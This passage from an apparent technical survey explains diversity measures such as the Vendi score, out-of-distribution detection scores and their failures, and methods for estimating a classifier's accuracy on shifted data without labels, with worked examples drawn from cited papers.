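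Average distance can be higher for a less diverse set of points. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives an example with 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. Stacking four points in each corner gives an average distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while an even grid gives 0.71.

A coverage measure corrects this. The user picks a distance t and counts the items in the largest group whose members are all more than t apart. With t = 0.3, the stacked corners give 4 and the grid gives 16. But the result depends on t, and at t = 1.5 both arrangements give 1. Finding the largest group is NP-hard, so exact computation is impractical for large sets.

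The Vendi score can fall when items move further apart. In an example from Mironov and Prokhorenkova, moving one of three points on a circle further from both others lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. The cause is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and is −1 when they are opposite. Two exactly opposite items have eigenvalues of 1 and 0, so they score 1, the same as duplicates. Mironov and Prokhorenkova want a diversity measure to rise whenever a distance grows, penalise duplicates and change smoothly. None of the existing measures they examined does all three, and the two they constructed that do are NP-hard to compute.

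### What diversity can't detect

Suppose the training data is half cats and half dogs, and similarity is 1 between animals of the same species and 0 otherwise, so the data has a diversity score of 2. The table compares four possible batches with this training data.

| Recent batch | Vendi score | Total variation from training | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half cats, half dogs | 2 | 0 | 0 |
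| Half airplanes, half ships | 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Only cats | 1 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| A quarter each of cats, dogs, airplanes and ships | 4 | 0.5 | 0.22 |

Although the classifier has no correct label for the airplanes and ships, they score the same as the cats and dogs. The score depends only on similarities within the batch, so it can't show where the batch lies relative to the training data. The score halves for the batch of cats, even though every item in it is familiar. The last two rows have the same divergence, but diversity rose in one and fell in the other.

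The formula for MMD includes a term that diversity statistics lack. In the running example, the formula was 0.38 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.32. The first two numbers are the average similarities within each sample, and their inverses, 2.63 and 2.94, are diversity scores (Vendi scores of order 2, which replace the exponential of the entropy with 1/Σλᵢ²). Only the third number, the average similarity between the samples, depends on where one sample lies relative to the other. The "diversity shift" measured in OoD-Bench, a benchmark for shifted data, is a divergence despite its name, because it compares two distributions.

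Diversity scores can nevertheless produce a divergence if one of them covers the two batches together. *Stronger Coreset Bounds for Kernel Density Estimators via Chaining* (2023) writes the Jensen-Shannon divergence as the entropy of the average distribution minus the average of the two entropies. Pooling two batches of equal size averages their category shares. With all-or-nothing similarity, the logarithm of the Vendi score is the entropy of those shares, so

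JS(A, B) = ln V(A and B pooled) − ½ [ln V(A) + ln V(B)]

Pooling the cats and dogs with the airplanes and ships gives a score of 4, so the formula gives ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69, the largest possible value. In the running example, the pooled shares are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which give a score of 2.97, and the formula gives 0.03, as in the last section. If one batch is larger, the engineer must weight the items so that each batch counts for half. *The Representation Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2023) extends the approach to graded similarity by using the entropy of the eigenvalues.

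In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) measure how much adding a new input would raise the training data's diversity score. Adding another cat to 100 cats and 100 dogs leaves the score at 2.00, while adding an airplane raises it to 2.06. Their detector does an order-2 version of this calculation within each class to which the model gives a high probability, and weights the results by those probabilities. Across three ImageNet models and five collections of unfamiliar images, its average AUROC was 0.885, against 0.868 for the best of eleven other detectors. The detector matched that result with a 1% sample of the training data.

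### Embeddings, sample size and cost

A Vendi score is hard to interpret without knowing its similarity function. For images and text, this function usually compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent each item. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) scored the same chest X-rays at 2.96 using raw pixels, 5.24 using features from the image network Inception, and 28.49 using descriptions of edge directions. Rankings can change too. Among nine sets of handwritten digits, the thickened digits scored lowest by pixels and highest by edge directions. Repeating the comparison with several embeddings is a sensible precaution. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) used five embeddings to compare ways of generating ideas with language models, and the same method ranked first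 with all five.

The score also tends to grow with the number of items, because small samples miss rare kinds. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, proved that the expected logarithm of the score never falls as a random sample grows. For r categories and a large sample of n items, the classical estimate of the shortfall in entropy is (r − 1)/(2n). With 1,000 categories and 10,000 items, the estimate is about 0.05, which makes the score about 5% too low. Because sampling error lowers the measured diversity of a small batch, a fair comparison needs sets of equal size. Sampling error had the opposite effect on the PSI, raising it in the false alarms of the last section.

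How many samples the score needs to settle depends on the kernel. In *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, Ospanov and Farnia (2024) used 768-dimensional embeddings of ImageNet photographs. With cosine similarity the score had nearly settled at 5,000 images, but with a Gaussian kernel it was still rising at 20,000. Cosine similarity allows at most 768 non-zero eigenvalues for these embeddings, which caps the score. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) relies on such a cap, at 1,024, to compare large datasets of different sizes, but acknowledges that this does not entirely remove the effect of size.

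Exact calculations rarely use more than 20,000 items, because the time to find the eigenvalues of an n × n matrix grows with n³. With cosine similarity and embeddings of d numbers, a d × d matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues, so the time grows only in proportion to n. For other kernels, Ospanov and Farnia suggest keeping the t largest eigenvalues and dividing the sum of the rest equally among them, which requires a sample size proportional to t. The order-2 score is one divided by the average squared similarity, so it can be calculated without eigenvalues, and it converges for every kernel. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends low orders for sensitivity to rare items and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

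### Training-set diversity as a forecast

Sourget and colleagues tested whether a more diverse training set produces a better classifier. Their X-rays came from one Spanish hospital with two scanners. They built five training sets, trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on each to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and measured its AUROC on held-out images from the same hospital. Each AUROC is an average over five trained models.

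| Training set | Pneumothorax cases | Vendi, pixels | Vendi, Inception | Fréchet distance to test set | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 196 | 2.75 | 5.07 | 2.86 | 0.813 |
| All patients | 306 | 2.96 | 5.24 | 0.57 | 0.796 |
| Women | 110 | 3.09 | 5.19 | 2.81 | 0.762 |
| Philips scanner | 270 | 2.87 | 6.07 | 9.82 | 0.652 |
| ImagingDynamics scanner | 36 | 2.56 | 3.96 | 13.17 | 0.546 |

The Vendi score's rank correlation with AUROC was 0.3 on pixels, 0.1 on Inception features and 0.0 on edge directions. The Fréchet distance, which is a divergence, reached 0.7, counting a smaller distance as better, but it had the advantage of using the test images. A measure of variety in the radiologists' reports reached 0.8, although its values for the five sets were the same to two decimal places.

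With only five training sets, 12% of random orderings would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more. The sets also differ in the number of pneumothorax cases, and 36 cases may be enough to explain the last row. The experiment with nine sets of digits can't settle the question, because its AUROCs were all between 0.989 and 0.994.

A radiology resident interviewed for the study named the scanner as the main source of diversity in X-rays. Adding a second scanner made the training data more varied, but it also gave the model a shortcut. Pneumothorax appeared in 0.63% of the Philips training images and only 0.08% of the ImagingDynamics ones, so a model trained on both could gain accuracy just by recognising the scanner. The model trained on all patients had an AUROC of 0.796 overall, but only 0.636 on Philips images and 0.525 on ImagingDynamics images taken separately. The model trained on Philips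 images alone reached 0.666 on the ImagingDynamics images, although that test group contained only three cases.

Diversity predicted performance better in larger experiments with language models. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models on subsets of synthetic problems and compared subsets of equal size. They computed the Vendi score from gradients, which describe how each example would change the parameters of a small language model. The score's rank correlation with performance on unfamiliar benchmarks was 0.90 for mathematics and 0.89 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. With ordinary text embeddings, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.84.

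Diversity scores based on text embeddings can also rank datasets in the wrong order. Jung and colleagues built one set of 100,000 mathematics problems with many patterns of reasoning but few topics, and another with the reverse. In a comparison of 10,000-problem subsets, the second set had the higher embedding-based diversity score (24.5 against 22.0), but models trained on the first did far better on unfamiliar benchmarks (54.8 against 38.2). The gradient-based score ranked the two sets correctly.

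Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026), in *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, found a limit to this result. They used the same kind of gradient features on ImageNet, with a faster algorithm that could search directly for subsets with very high Vendi scores. Among subsets of equal size, accuracy on ordinary test images rose with the Vendi score at first and then fell. A coverage measure called facility location, which adds up how similar each image in the full collection is to its nearest chosen image, predicted accuracy much better from the same features. This is probably because facility location favors subsets that represent the whole collection, while a subset of unusual images can have a very high Vendi score. Friedman and Dieng also warn that random noise can score high.

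*Predict Training Data Quality via Its Geometry in Metric Space* (Ba, Abolhasani and Pan, 2025) also reports lower text classification accuracy at higher Vendi scores. Its evidence is weak because the average scores of its three kinds of subset ranged only from 1.14 to 1.16, and the differences in accuracy were no larger than the variation between runs.

Training-set diversity is therefore most useful for choosing among candidate training sets of the same size from the same source, with features that suit the task. It predicts robustness to a particular shift poorly because it does not depend on the data that arrives later. If the hospital buys a third scanner, the diversity of the old X-rays will not show whether the new ones resemble them.

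## Scoring a single input as out of distribution

A router decides about one input at a time, so it needs a score that it can calculate from that input alone. An image classifier first turns an image x into a list of features z, often a few thousand numbers, in the layer before the output. It then turns the features into one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Some out-of-distribution (OOD) scores use the probabilities or logits, some use the features or gradients, and others need additional models. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more unusual input.

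| Score | What it needs | Added cost per input |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Class probabilities | Almost none |
| Energy | Logits | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features, and labelled training data to fit the class means | One distance per class |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Features, and the stored features of training data (no labels) | A search through the stored features |
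| Ensemble disagreement | Several trained models | One pass through each model |
| Gradient norm | Model internals, and a loss that needs no label | A forward pass and part of a backward pass |
| Likelihood or perplexity | A generative model of the inputs (no labels) | One pass through that model, or many for a diffusion model |

### Confidence and energy

The simplest score is one minus the highest class probability:

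s(x) = 1 − max over c of p(c | x)

It works even when a model's owner shares only the probabilities. However, those probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the softmax discards their overall level. The energy score keeps it:

E(x) = −ln Σ exp(f_c(x))

Here f_c(x) is the logit for class c. Suppose one input has logits (5, 1, 0) and another has (10, 6, 5). Each logit in the second set is 5 higher, so both inputs have a top probability of 0.976. Their energies are about −5.0 and −10.0, so the energy score ranks the first input as more unusual. Ranking inputs with smaller logits as more unusual is often right, because a familiar object tends to activate the classifier's learned features strongly and so produce large logits. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because adding the same number to every logit of a training image leaves the loss unchanged, so training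 does not directly control the logits' overall level.

Both scores fail when the model assigns high confidence to an unfamiliar input or low confidence to one from its training distribution. Li and colleagues found many examples of the second failure in ImageNet, where a photograph may show several objects but has only one official label. Classifiers were much less confident on these photographs than on others, and logit-based scores separated them from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The first failure occurred with pictures of striped textures, which the models labelled about as confidently as ordinary ImageNet photographs.

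### Distance in feature space

Distance scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance allows for the fact that some features vary more than others. In its squared form, the score is

M(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average feature vector of class c and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Take a single class with two uncorrelated features, a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 1. The point (0, 3) is closer to the mean than (4, 0) in ordinary distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 9/1 = 9, against 16/4 = 4 for the other point. It is three standard deviations from the mean in a direction in which the data varies little, while (4, 0) is only two standard deviations away.

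The formula treats each class as one bell-shaped cloud. If half of a class has a feature value near −3 and half near +3, the mean is 0. An input in the empty gap at 0 then gets the lowest possible score, even though no training example is anywhere near it. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem by using the stored examples themselves:

N(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training example. The input in the gap is now about 3 away from its nearest neighbours, so it scores high. This method needs much more storage. With 2,048 features per image, ImageNet's 1.28 million training images take up about 10 gigabytes, while the class means and covariance matrix need about 25 megabytes. Keeping only a sample of the training data reduces the storage needed.

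A detector can improve when some training examples are left out of its fitting data. Guérin and colleagues tested a detector that draws a box around each class's training features and flags any input that falls outside the box for its predicted class. Excluding training images that the classifier got wrong made the boxes tighter. The detector then caught 77% of the classifier's errors on average, up from 75%, and about 68% of its alarms were still correct.

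No distance formula can separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones if their features coincide. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

Even when some features separate familiar from unfamiliar images, the detector has no information about which ones to use. Li and colleagues gave the Mahalanobis method this information by using both kinds of image to choose the feature directions. This raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average across four ImageNet models. But for one of these models, the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. This is a serious obstacle in practice, because an engineer who knew in advance what the unfamiliar images would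 look like could train a classifier to recognise them instead.

### Disagreement between models

Several models trained from different random starting points usually agree on familiar inputs and may disagree on others. A common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their predictions:

D(x) = H(average of pₘ) − average of H(pₘ)

Here H is the entropy and pₘ is the vector of class probabilities from model m. If two models both give a blurred picture probabilities of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog, the average prediction is uncertain but D is 0. If one model is 99% sure of a cat and the other is 99% sure of a dog, the average prediction is the same, but D is 0.64. The score can therefore separate an ambiguous picture from one that the models didn't learn to label from the training data. An ensemble of five models takes five times as much computation to train and run as one model.

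Li and colleagues object that this kind of uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulates, even though unfamiliar inputs stay unfamiliar. When they estimated the uncertainty in the last layer of a three-class classifier, adding training data lowered the uncertainty and made detection worse. The experiment is less conclusive for ensembles of large networks, which can agree on every familiar input and still differ on unfamiliar ones, where the training data doesn't constrain their answers. But they may also agree on unfamiliar inputs, particularly if they share an architecture and have learned the same shortcuts.

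### Gradients and a recent case from driving

A gradient score measures how strongly an input pulls on the model. If L is a loss and h is a set of internal values or parameters, the score is the length of the gradient:

G(x) = ‖∇ₕ L‖

A loss L normally compares the model's output with the correct answer, which is not available when the input arrives, so L needs a substitute target. Depending on the substitute, the length of the gradient at the logits can rise or fall with uncertainty. If L compares the output with the model's own top class, the length is 0.03 for the confident logits (5, 1, 0) and 0.82 for three equal logits. If L compares the output with equal probabilities for all classes, the lengths are 0.79 and 0.

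*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) describes an out-of-distribution detector for models that predict how nearby road users will move. When the car makes a prediction, it has already observed several seconds of each vehicle's path. The detector predicts the second half of that path from the first half and compares the result with what the vehicle did. The score is the length of the resulting loss's gradient at the input to the last layer. The team trained only an additional decoder, so the original model's predictions don't change.

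On real driving data, where the unfamiliar scenes came from new cities and new kinds of weather, the score reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.57 for the best earlier method. On a second dataset, right turns, left turns or fast driving were left out of the training data, and the score detected them with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79. These are clear improvements, but an AUROC of 0.71 is still far from reliable.

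The loss itself was almost useless as a score, with an AUROC of 0.51, possibly because it penalises large errors less when a forecast is vague. For a bell-shaped forecast with standard deviation σ that misses by e metres, the loss is e²/(2σ²) + ln σ plus a constant, and the gradient with respect to the predicted position has size e/σ². A miss of 1 metre with σ = 0.5 and a miss of 2.2 metres with σ = 2 have nearly the same loss, but their gradients are 4 and 0.55. The gradient is therefore largest for forecasts that were precise and wrong. The choice of layer also mattered, since the gradient with respect to all the parameters reached an AUROC of only 0.59, and an engineer could not check that choice without examples of shifted data.

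### Likelihood and why it fails

A more direct approach is to train a generative model of the inputs and flag anything to which it gives a low probability density p(x). The score is −ln p(x). For a text of n tokens (words or parts of words), the usual version is perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

A model that gives every token a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. Scoring inputs by perplexity needs no labels and seems to measure what a detector should.

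Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that a generative model can assign higher likelihoods to out-of-distribution images than to images from its training distribution. They trained Glow, a generative model that can calculate exact densities, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher likelihood, while photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the density of a typical house-number image was about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing, and two other types of generative model had the same problem. However, Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher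 likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images.

A model trained on CIFAR-10 practically never generates house numbers, even if it assigns them high density. This is possible because the probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume. For example, if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which is about 850 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 heads. But there are so many sequences with about 75 heads that all heads practically never occurs. In information theory, the sequences with close to 75 heads are called the typical set.

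Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, start from this difference between the typical set and the region of highest density. In their view, images of house numbers are like the sequence of all heads, and a detector should check whether an input is typical rather than whether its density is high. One such test flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low.

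Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation. They argue that it implies images of house numbers are possible but extremely rare draws from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, whereas nobody would expect to draw one even from infinitely many samples. They also consider the choice of typical set arbitrary. For flips of a coin biased toward heads, replacing one sequence that has 75 heads with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size and slightly higher total probability, in which all heads counts as normal.

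They blame errors in the model instead, and show how small these errors can be. Suppose there are a million familiar images, all equally likely, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones that should have probability zero. If the model gives 1% of its probability to the unfamiliar images, each of them gets 0.000001, while each familiar image gets 0.00000099. Every unfamiliar image is now more likely than any familiar one, yet 99% of the images the model generates are familiar. With only 100 unfamiliar images, giving them 0.01% is enough. A model can therefore generate excellent images and still be useless as a detector. On this account, typicality tests can still help, because they compensate for a known error in the model.

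Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain why the failure occurs in only one direction. Simple images vary in fewer independent directions than complex ones, so they occupy a much thinner region. A model can give that region a very high density without giving it much total probability. Their detector therefore estimates the number of independent directions around each input and accepts the input only if both this number and the likelihood are high. It matched or beat the best earlier methods that used the same generative models. However, *Resultant* (2024) still describes the debate about the cause as unresolved.

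Another repair is to compare two likelihoods:

s(x) = ln q(x) − ln p(x)

Here q is a model of what unfamiliar inputs might look like. One version derives q from an ordinary image compressor. House numbers are smooth and compress well, so q(x) is also high for them, which offsets much of their high p(x). *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) uses the original language model as q and a version fine-tuned on the familiar texts as p. A rare word lowers both likelihoods, so it affects the score less. The paper points out that using the plain likelihood amounts to assuming that q is uniform, so that every possible input is equally likely to appear as an unfamiliar one.

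Likelihood scores can also be slow with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. *SCOPED* (Barkley and Culbertson, 2025) replaced the likelihood with two measurements of how the density changes around an input. This cut the number of passes through the model to about a tenth and came close to the accuracy of the strongest diffusion-based methods.

A more accurate model of the familiar data can be a worse detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar values follow a curve of the same shape centred on 2. The correct model of the familiar values has an AUROC of 0.86, because it also flags values far below 0, which are almost never unfamiliar. A wrong model centred far below 0 flags only high values and has an AUROC of 0.92. Li and colleagues see this as a flaw in using likelihood at all. Zhang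 and colleagues found a similar effect in an image experiment, but they note that it occurs only when the two distributions overlap. Without overlap, a perfect model gives every unfamiliar input a density of zero and detects all of them. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the unfamiliar inputs that matter in practice could also have come from the training distribution.

### When detection is possible at all

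Zhang and colleagues also proved that practically any score will fail to distinguish some unfamiliar sources from the familiar one, because reducing an input with many dimensions to a single number discards information. The choice of score determines which unfamiliar sources go undetected. For example, suppose familiar inputs are pairs of independent numbers, both drawn from the same bell curve centred on 0. An unfamiliar source could produce pairs with the same distribution of distances from the centre, but only pairs whose two numbers have the same sign. The familiar density depends only on distance from the centre, so likelihood scores have the same distribution for both sources, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5 even with a perfect model.

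Learning theory offers a more general way to ask what is possible. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whether an algorithm A that sees only familiar data can approach the best available detector as the data grows. In the extended version, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, write the condition as

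E[R(A(S)) − inf over h of R(h)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0

Here S is a training set of n examples, and R(h) is the expected loss of a candidate h on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The same bound ε(n) must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration.

Fang and colleagues prove that out-of-distribution detection is not learnable if the sources of familiar and unfamiliar inputs can be anything, because the sources may overlap. It can also be unlearnable when they never overlap. For detectors built from standard fully connected networks, detection with non-overlapping sources is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take 256³⁰⁷² values, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a training set of realistic size. They also prove more encouraging results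 for unfamiliar images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both meaning and style, and conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, weakened the requirement by allowing the necessary amount of data to depend on the sources. Even then, a lack of overlap between the sources is not enough to make detection learnable, because an unfamiliar input can lie arbitrarily close to a familiar one. Detection becomes learnable if the two sources are always more than some known distance τ apart. The detector can then accept an input only if it lies within τ of a training example, which is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects familiar ones only where the training data has gaps.

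Filling those gaps may take a huge amount of data. If ten examples are enough to cover one dimension, covering d dimensions takes roughly 10ᵈ examples. Detectors therefore use features rather than pixels, but the gap of τ must then exist between the features. There was no such gap in the experiment with cats and dogs, so more training data from the three known classes would not have made this rule work with those features.

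### Near and far inputs

Benchmarks distinguish near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data, from far-OOD inputs, which are obviously different. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a fox is near and a photograph of gravel is far. OpenOOD, a benchmark from 2022 with an extended version in 2023, made this comparison standard. In the 2023 results for ImageNet, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC about five points lower than maximum softmax probability on near-OOD images, and about five points higher on far-OOD images. This is probably because far images differ from the training data in many features, which makes their distance from it large. A near image may differ in only a few features, but it often resembles two known classes, which lowers the classifier's confidence.

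Rankings also change from one near-OOD test to another. *RankOOD* (2025) reports results for maximum softmax probability and relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the mean of all the training data to cancel variation that every class shares. The relative distance had the higher AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data (0.898 against 0.880). The two methods were nearly tied on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and softmax probability was ahead on ImageNet-200 (0.833 against 0.826). At a true positive rate of 95%, the false positive rate averaged 49% for the relative distance and 53% for softmax probability. Maximum softmax probability, the simplest score, dates from 2016 and is still competitive on near-OOD images, but neither score is accurate enough to be a reliable filter by itself.

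Adding scores doesn't reliably improve detection. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis distance and the maximum softmax probability on the same scale and summed them. The sum helped some models detect textures, but it had no clear advantage on two other sets of out-of-distribution images.

### Whether these scores answer the right question

Li and colleagues conclude from such failures that the whole approach is misdirected. Logit-based scores measure whether the model is unsure which known label applies, and feature-based scores measure whether its internal representation of the input is unusual. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source, so either can flag an in-distribution input or miss an out-of-distribution one.

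They also tested several proposed remedies. One adds an "anything else" class to the classifier. They trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the model to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated images. It improved detection on most of their benchmarks of new classes, but lowered accuracy by more than ten percent on altered versions of familiar images, which the model should have handled.

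Out-of-distribution detection improves only slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate how well any feature-based detector could do. Even with a very large vision model, the classifier's AUROC was more than five points short of perfect on a difficult near-OOD test. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear detector might separate features that a linear one can't. But a detector that never sees the unfamiliar images is unlikely to do as well as this classifier.

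They advise directly estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. That requires an assumption about the other distribution, and the theorem of Zhang and colleagues shows that no choice of score avoids this. The critique is therefore more convincing about why current scores fail than about what should replace them. The scores still do reasonably well on benchmarks, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest this may be because real data has convenient properties, such as a clear gap between sources, that the worst cases in the theory lack. They leave the question to future work.

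Guérin and colleagues would instead judge detectors by how well they catch the model's errors. They compared six detectors on 27 unfamiliar datasets with two classifiers, and the ranking by OOD detection did not match the ranking by error detection. If the aim is to catch errors, confusing an uncertain label with an unfamiliar input is much less of a problem. A picture that could show either of two known classes is familiar, but the model is quite likely to mislabel it, so a low confidence score is useful.

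Unfamiliar inputs are still worth detecting when the model happens to label them correctly. Hodge and colleagues point out that safety arguments for a vehicle or robot cover only a defined set of operating conditions. If a car designed for Europe meets a Chinese traffic sign, it has left those conditions, and the evidence for its safety no longer applies even if it reads the sign correctly. A European sign that is rare in the training data falls within those conditions, so the car is supposed to handle it and its developers need to collect more examples. Testing an error detector only on European signs does not show how often it would miss errors on Chinese ones.

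## Estimating a model's accuracy on new data without labels

Measuring a model's accuracy requires correct labels, which often arrive late or never after deployment. A divergence test can show that the data has changed, but not how far accuracy has fallen. An operator considering a fallback needs to know whether it has fallen from 90% to 88% or to 50%. Several methods try to estimate accuracy using data that operators usually have, namely labelled examples from the training distribution and a batch of new, unlabelled inputs.

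### From distance to confidence

The obvious approach is to measure how far the data has shifted and use that distance to predict the loss of accuracy. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested this on twelve image models trained on ImageNet. They altered images artificially, for example by blurring them, and fitted a line relating each altered set's distance from the originals to the drop in accuracy. They then used the line to predict accuracy on natural shifts, including sketches, artistic renditions and video frames.

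The Fréchet distance predicted accuracy to within 3.9 percentage points on average for artificial changes that were not used to fit the line. On natural shifts, it did worse than taking the model's average confidence as its accuracy, which was off by 9.2 points. MMD was off by 10 points. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones was hardly better than assuming no loss of accuracy, which was off by 23 points. A distance grows with any change in the features, whether or not the change causes the model to make more errors, so a line fitted to blurred photographs may not fit sketches.

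The change in the model's average confidence worked better. The method, difference of confidences, assumes that accuracy falls by as much as confidence does:

estimated accuracy = validation accuracy − (mean confidence on validation data − mean confidence on new data)

If a model has 90% accuracy on the validation data and its mean confidence falls from 0.92 there to 0.80 on the new data, its estimated accuracy on the new data is 0.90 − (0.92 − 0.80) = 0.78, or 78%. Average confidence alone would give 80%. The formula gives a lower estimate because the model was overconfident by two points on the validation data, and the formula assumes that it still is.

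In this form the method was off by 7.2 points on the natural shifts. Models usually become more overconfident as the data moves further from their training data, so the estimate tends to be too high. Guillory and colleagues reduced the error to 5.0 points by fitting a line that relates the drop in accuracy to the drop in confidence on the artificial changes, as they had done for the distances. If accuracy had fallen by 1.5 points for every point that confidence fell on those changes, the estimate in the example would be 72% instead of 78%. Even the fitted version was off by 39 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that researchers chose because an ImageNet classifier mislabels them.

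### Thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count confident answers instead of averaging their confidence. Their method, average thresholded confidence, has three steps:

1. Score every labelled validation input by the model's confidence, using either the highest class probability or the negative entropy of all the probabilities.
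2. Find the threshold t at which the share of validation inputs scoring below t equals the model's error rate on them.
3. Count the share of new inputs that score below t, and report it as the estimated error rate.

If a model has a validation accuracy of 90%, the method sets a confidence threshold that 10% of validation inputs fall below. If 24% of the new inputs fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 76%. The estimate is correct whenever the number of new inputs below the threshold equals the number of errors, even if they aren't the same inputs, because confident errors above the threshold can offset low-confidence correct answers below it.

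On natural variants of ImageNet, the entropy version was off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 5.8 for difference of confidences and 6.0 for average confidence. For all three figures, Garg and colleagues first calibrated the model's confidence on validation data. The method did much worse when familiar classes contained new subtypes, such as when a model learns the class "dog" from some breeds and is then tested on others. On two datasets of this type, it was off by 11 and 18 points, while difference of confidences was off by 26 and 29.

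### Why no estimator works for every shift

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift. Even if the training distribution P(x, y) and the distribution of new inputs Q(x) are known perfectly, they determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new data only if they also determine Q(y | x), the new relation between input and label. Knowing Q(y | x) is enough to build the best possible classifier for the new data, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as solving the task itself.

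The earlier flu example shows why. At first, 5% of patients have flu and 14% have a fever. A model that knows only whether a patient has a fever does best by always answering "no flu", and is right 95% of the time. The share of patients with a fever then rises to 34%. If an epidemic has raised the share with flu to 30%, which is label shift, the model's accuracy is 70%. If the clinic is receiving more patients with a fever, of whom a third have flu as before, the change is covariate shift and the accuracy is 89%. The unlabelled data is the same in both cases, so a method that estimates the accuracy correctly in one case must be wrong in the other.

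Every estimator relies on an assumption about the shift, stated or not. Thresholded confidence sets a threshold so that the share of old inputs with confidence below it equals the model's error rate, and assumes that this equality also holds on new data. Garg and colleagues tested this assumption in a simple model where one feature determines the label and another is only correlated with it. In this model, the estimate is exact if the shift changes only the strength of that correlation, but the method can overestimate accuracy if the range of the feature that determines the label narrows.

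### Agreement between models

Another family of methods compares the answers of several models. When researchers plot many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on a shifted dataset, the points often lie close to a straight line. Drawing this line takes labels for the shifted data. But in 2022 Baek and colleagues found that agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, tends to follow the same line, and measuring agreement takes no labels. They called the pattern agreement-on-the-line. Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, write the relation as

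Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, which makes the line straighter. The engineer measures how often each pair of models agrees on familiar and on new data, fits a and b to those pairs, and puts each model's known accuracy into the formula. Suppose the fitted line has a slope of 1 and pairs that agree on 90% of familiar inputs agree on 80% of new ones. A model with an accuracy of 85% on familiar data then has an estimated accuracy of about 72% on the new data.

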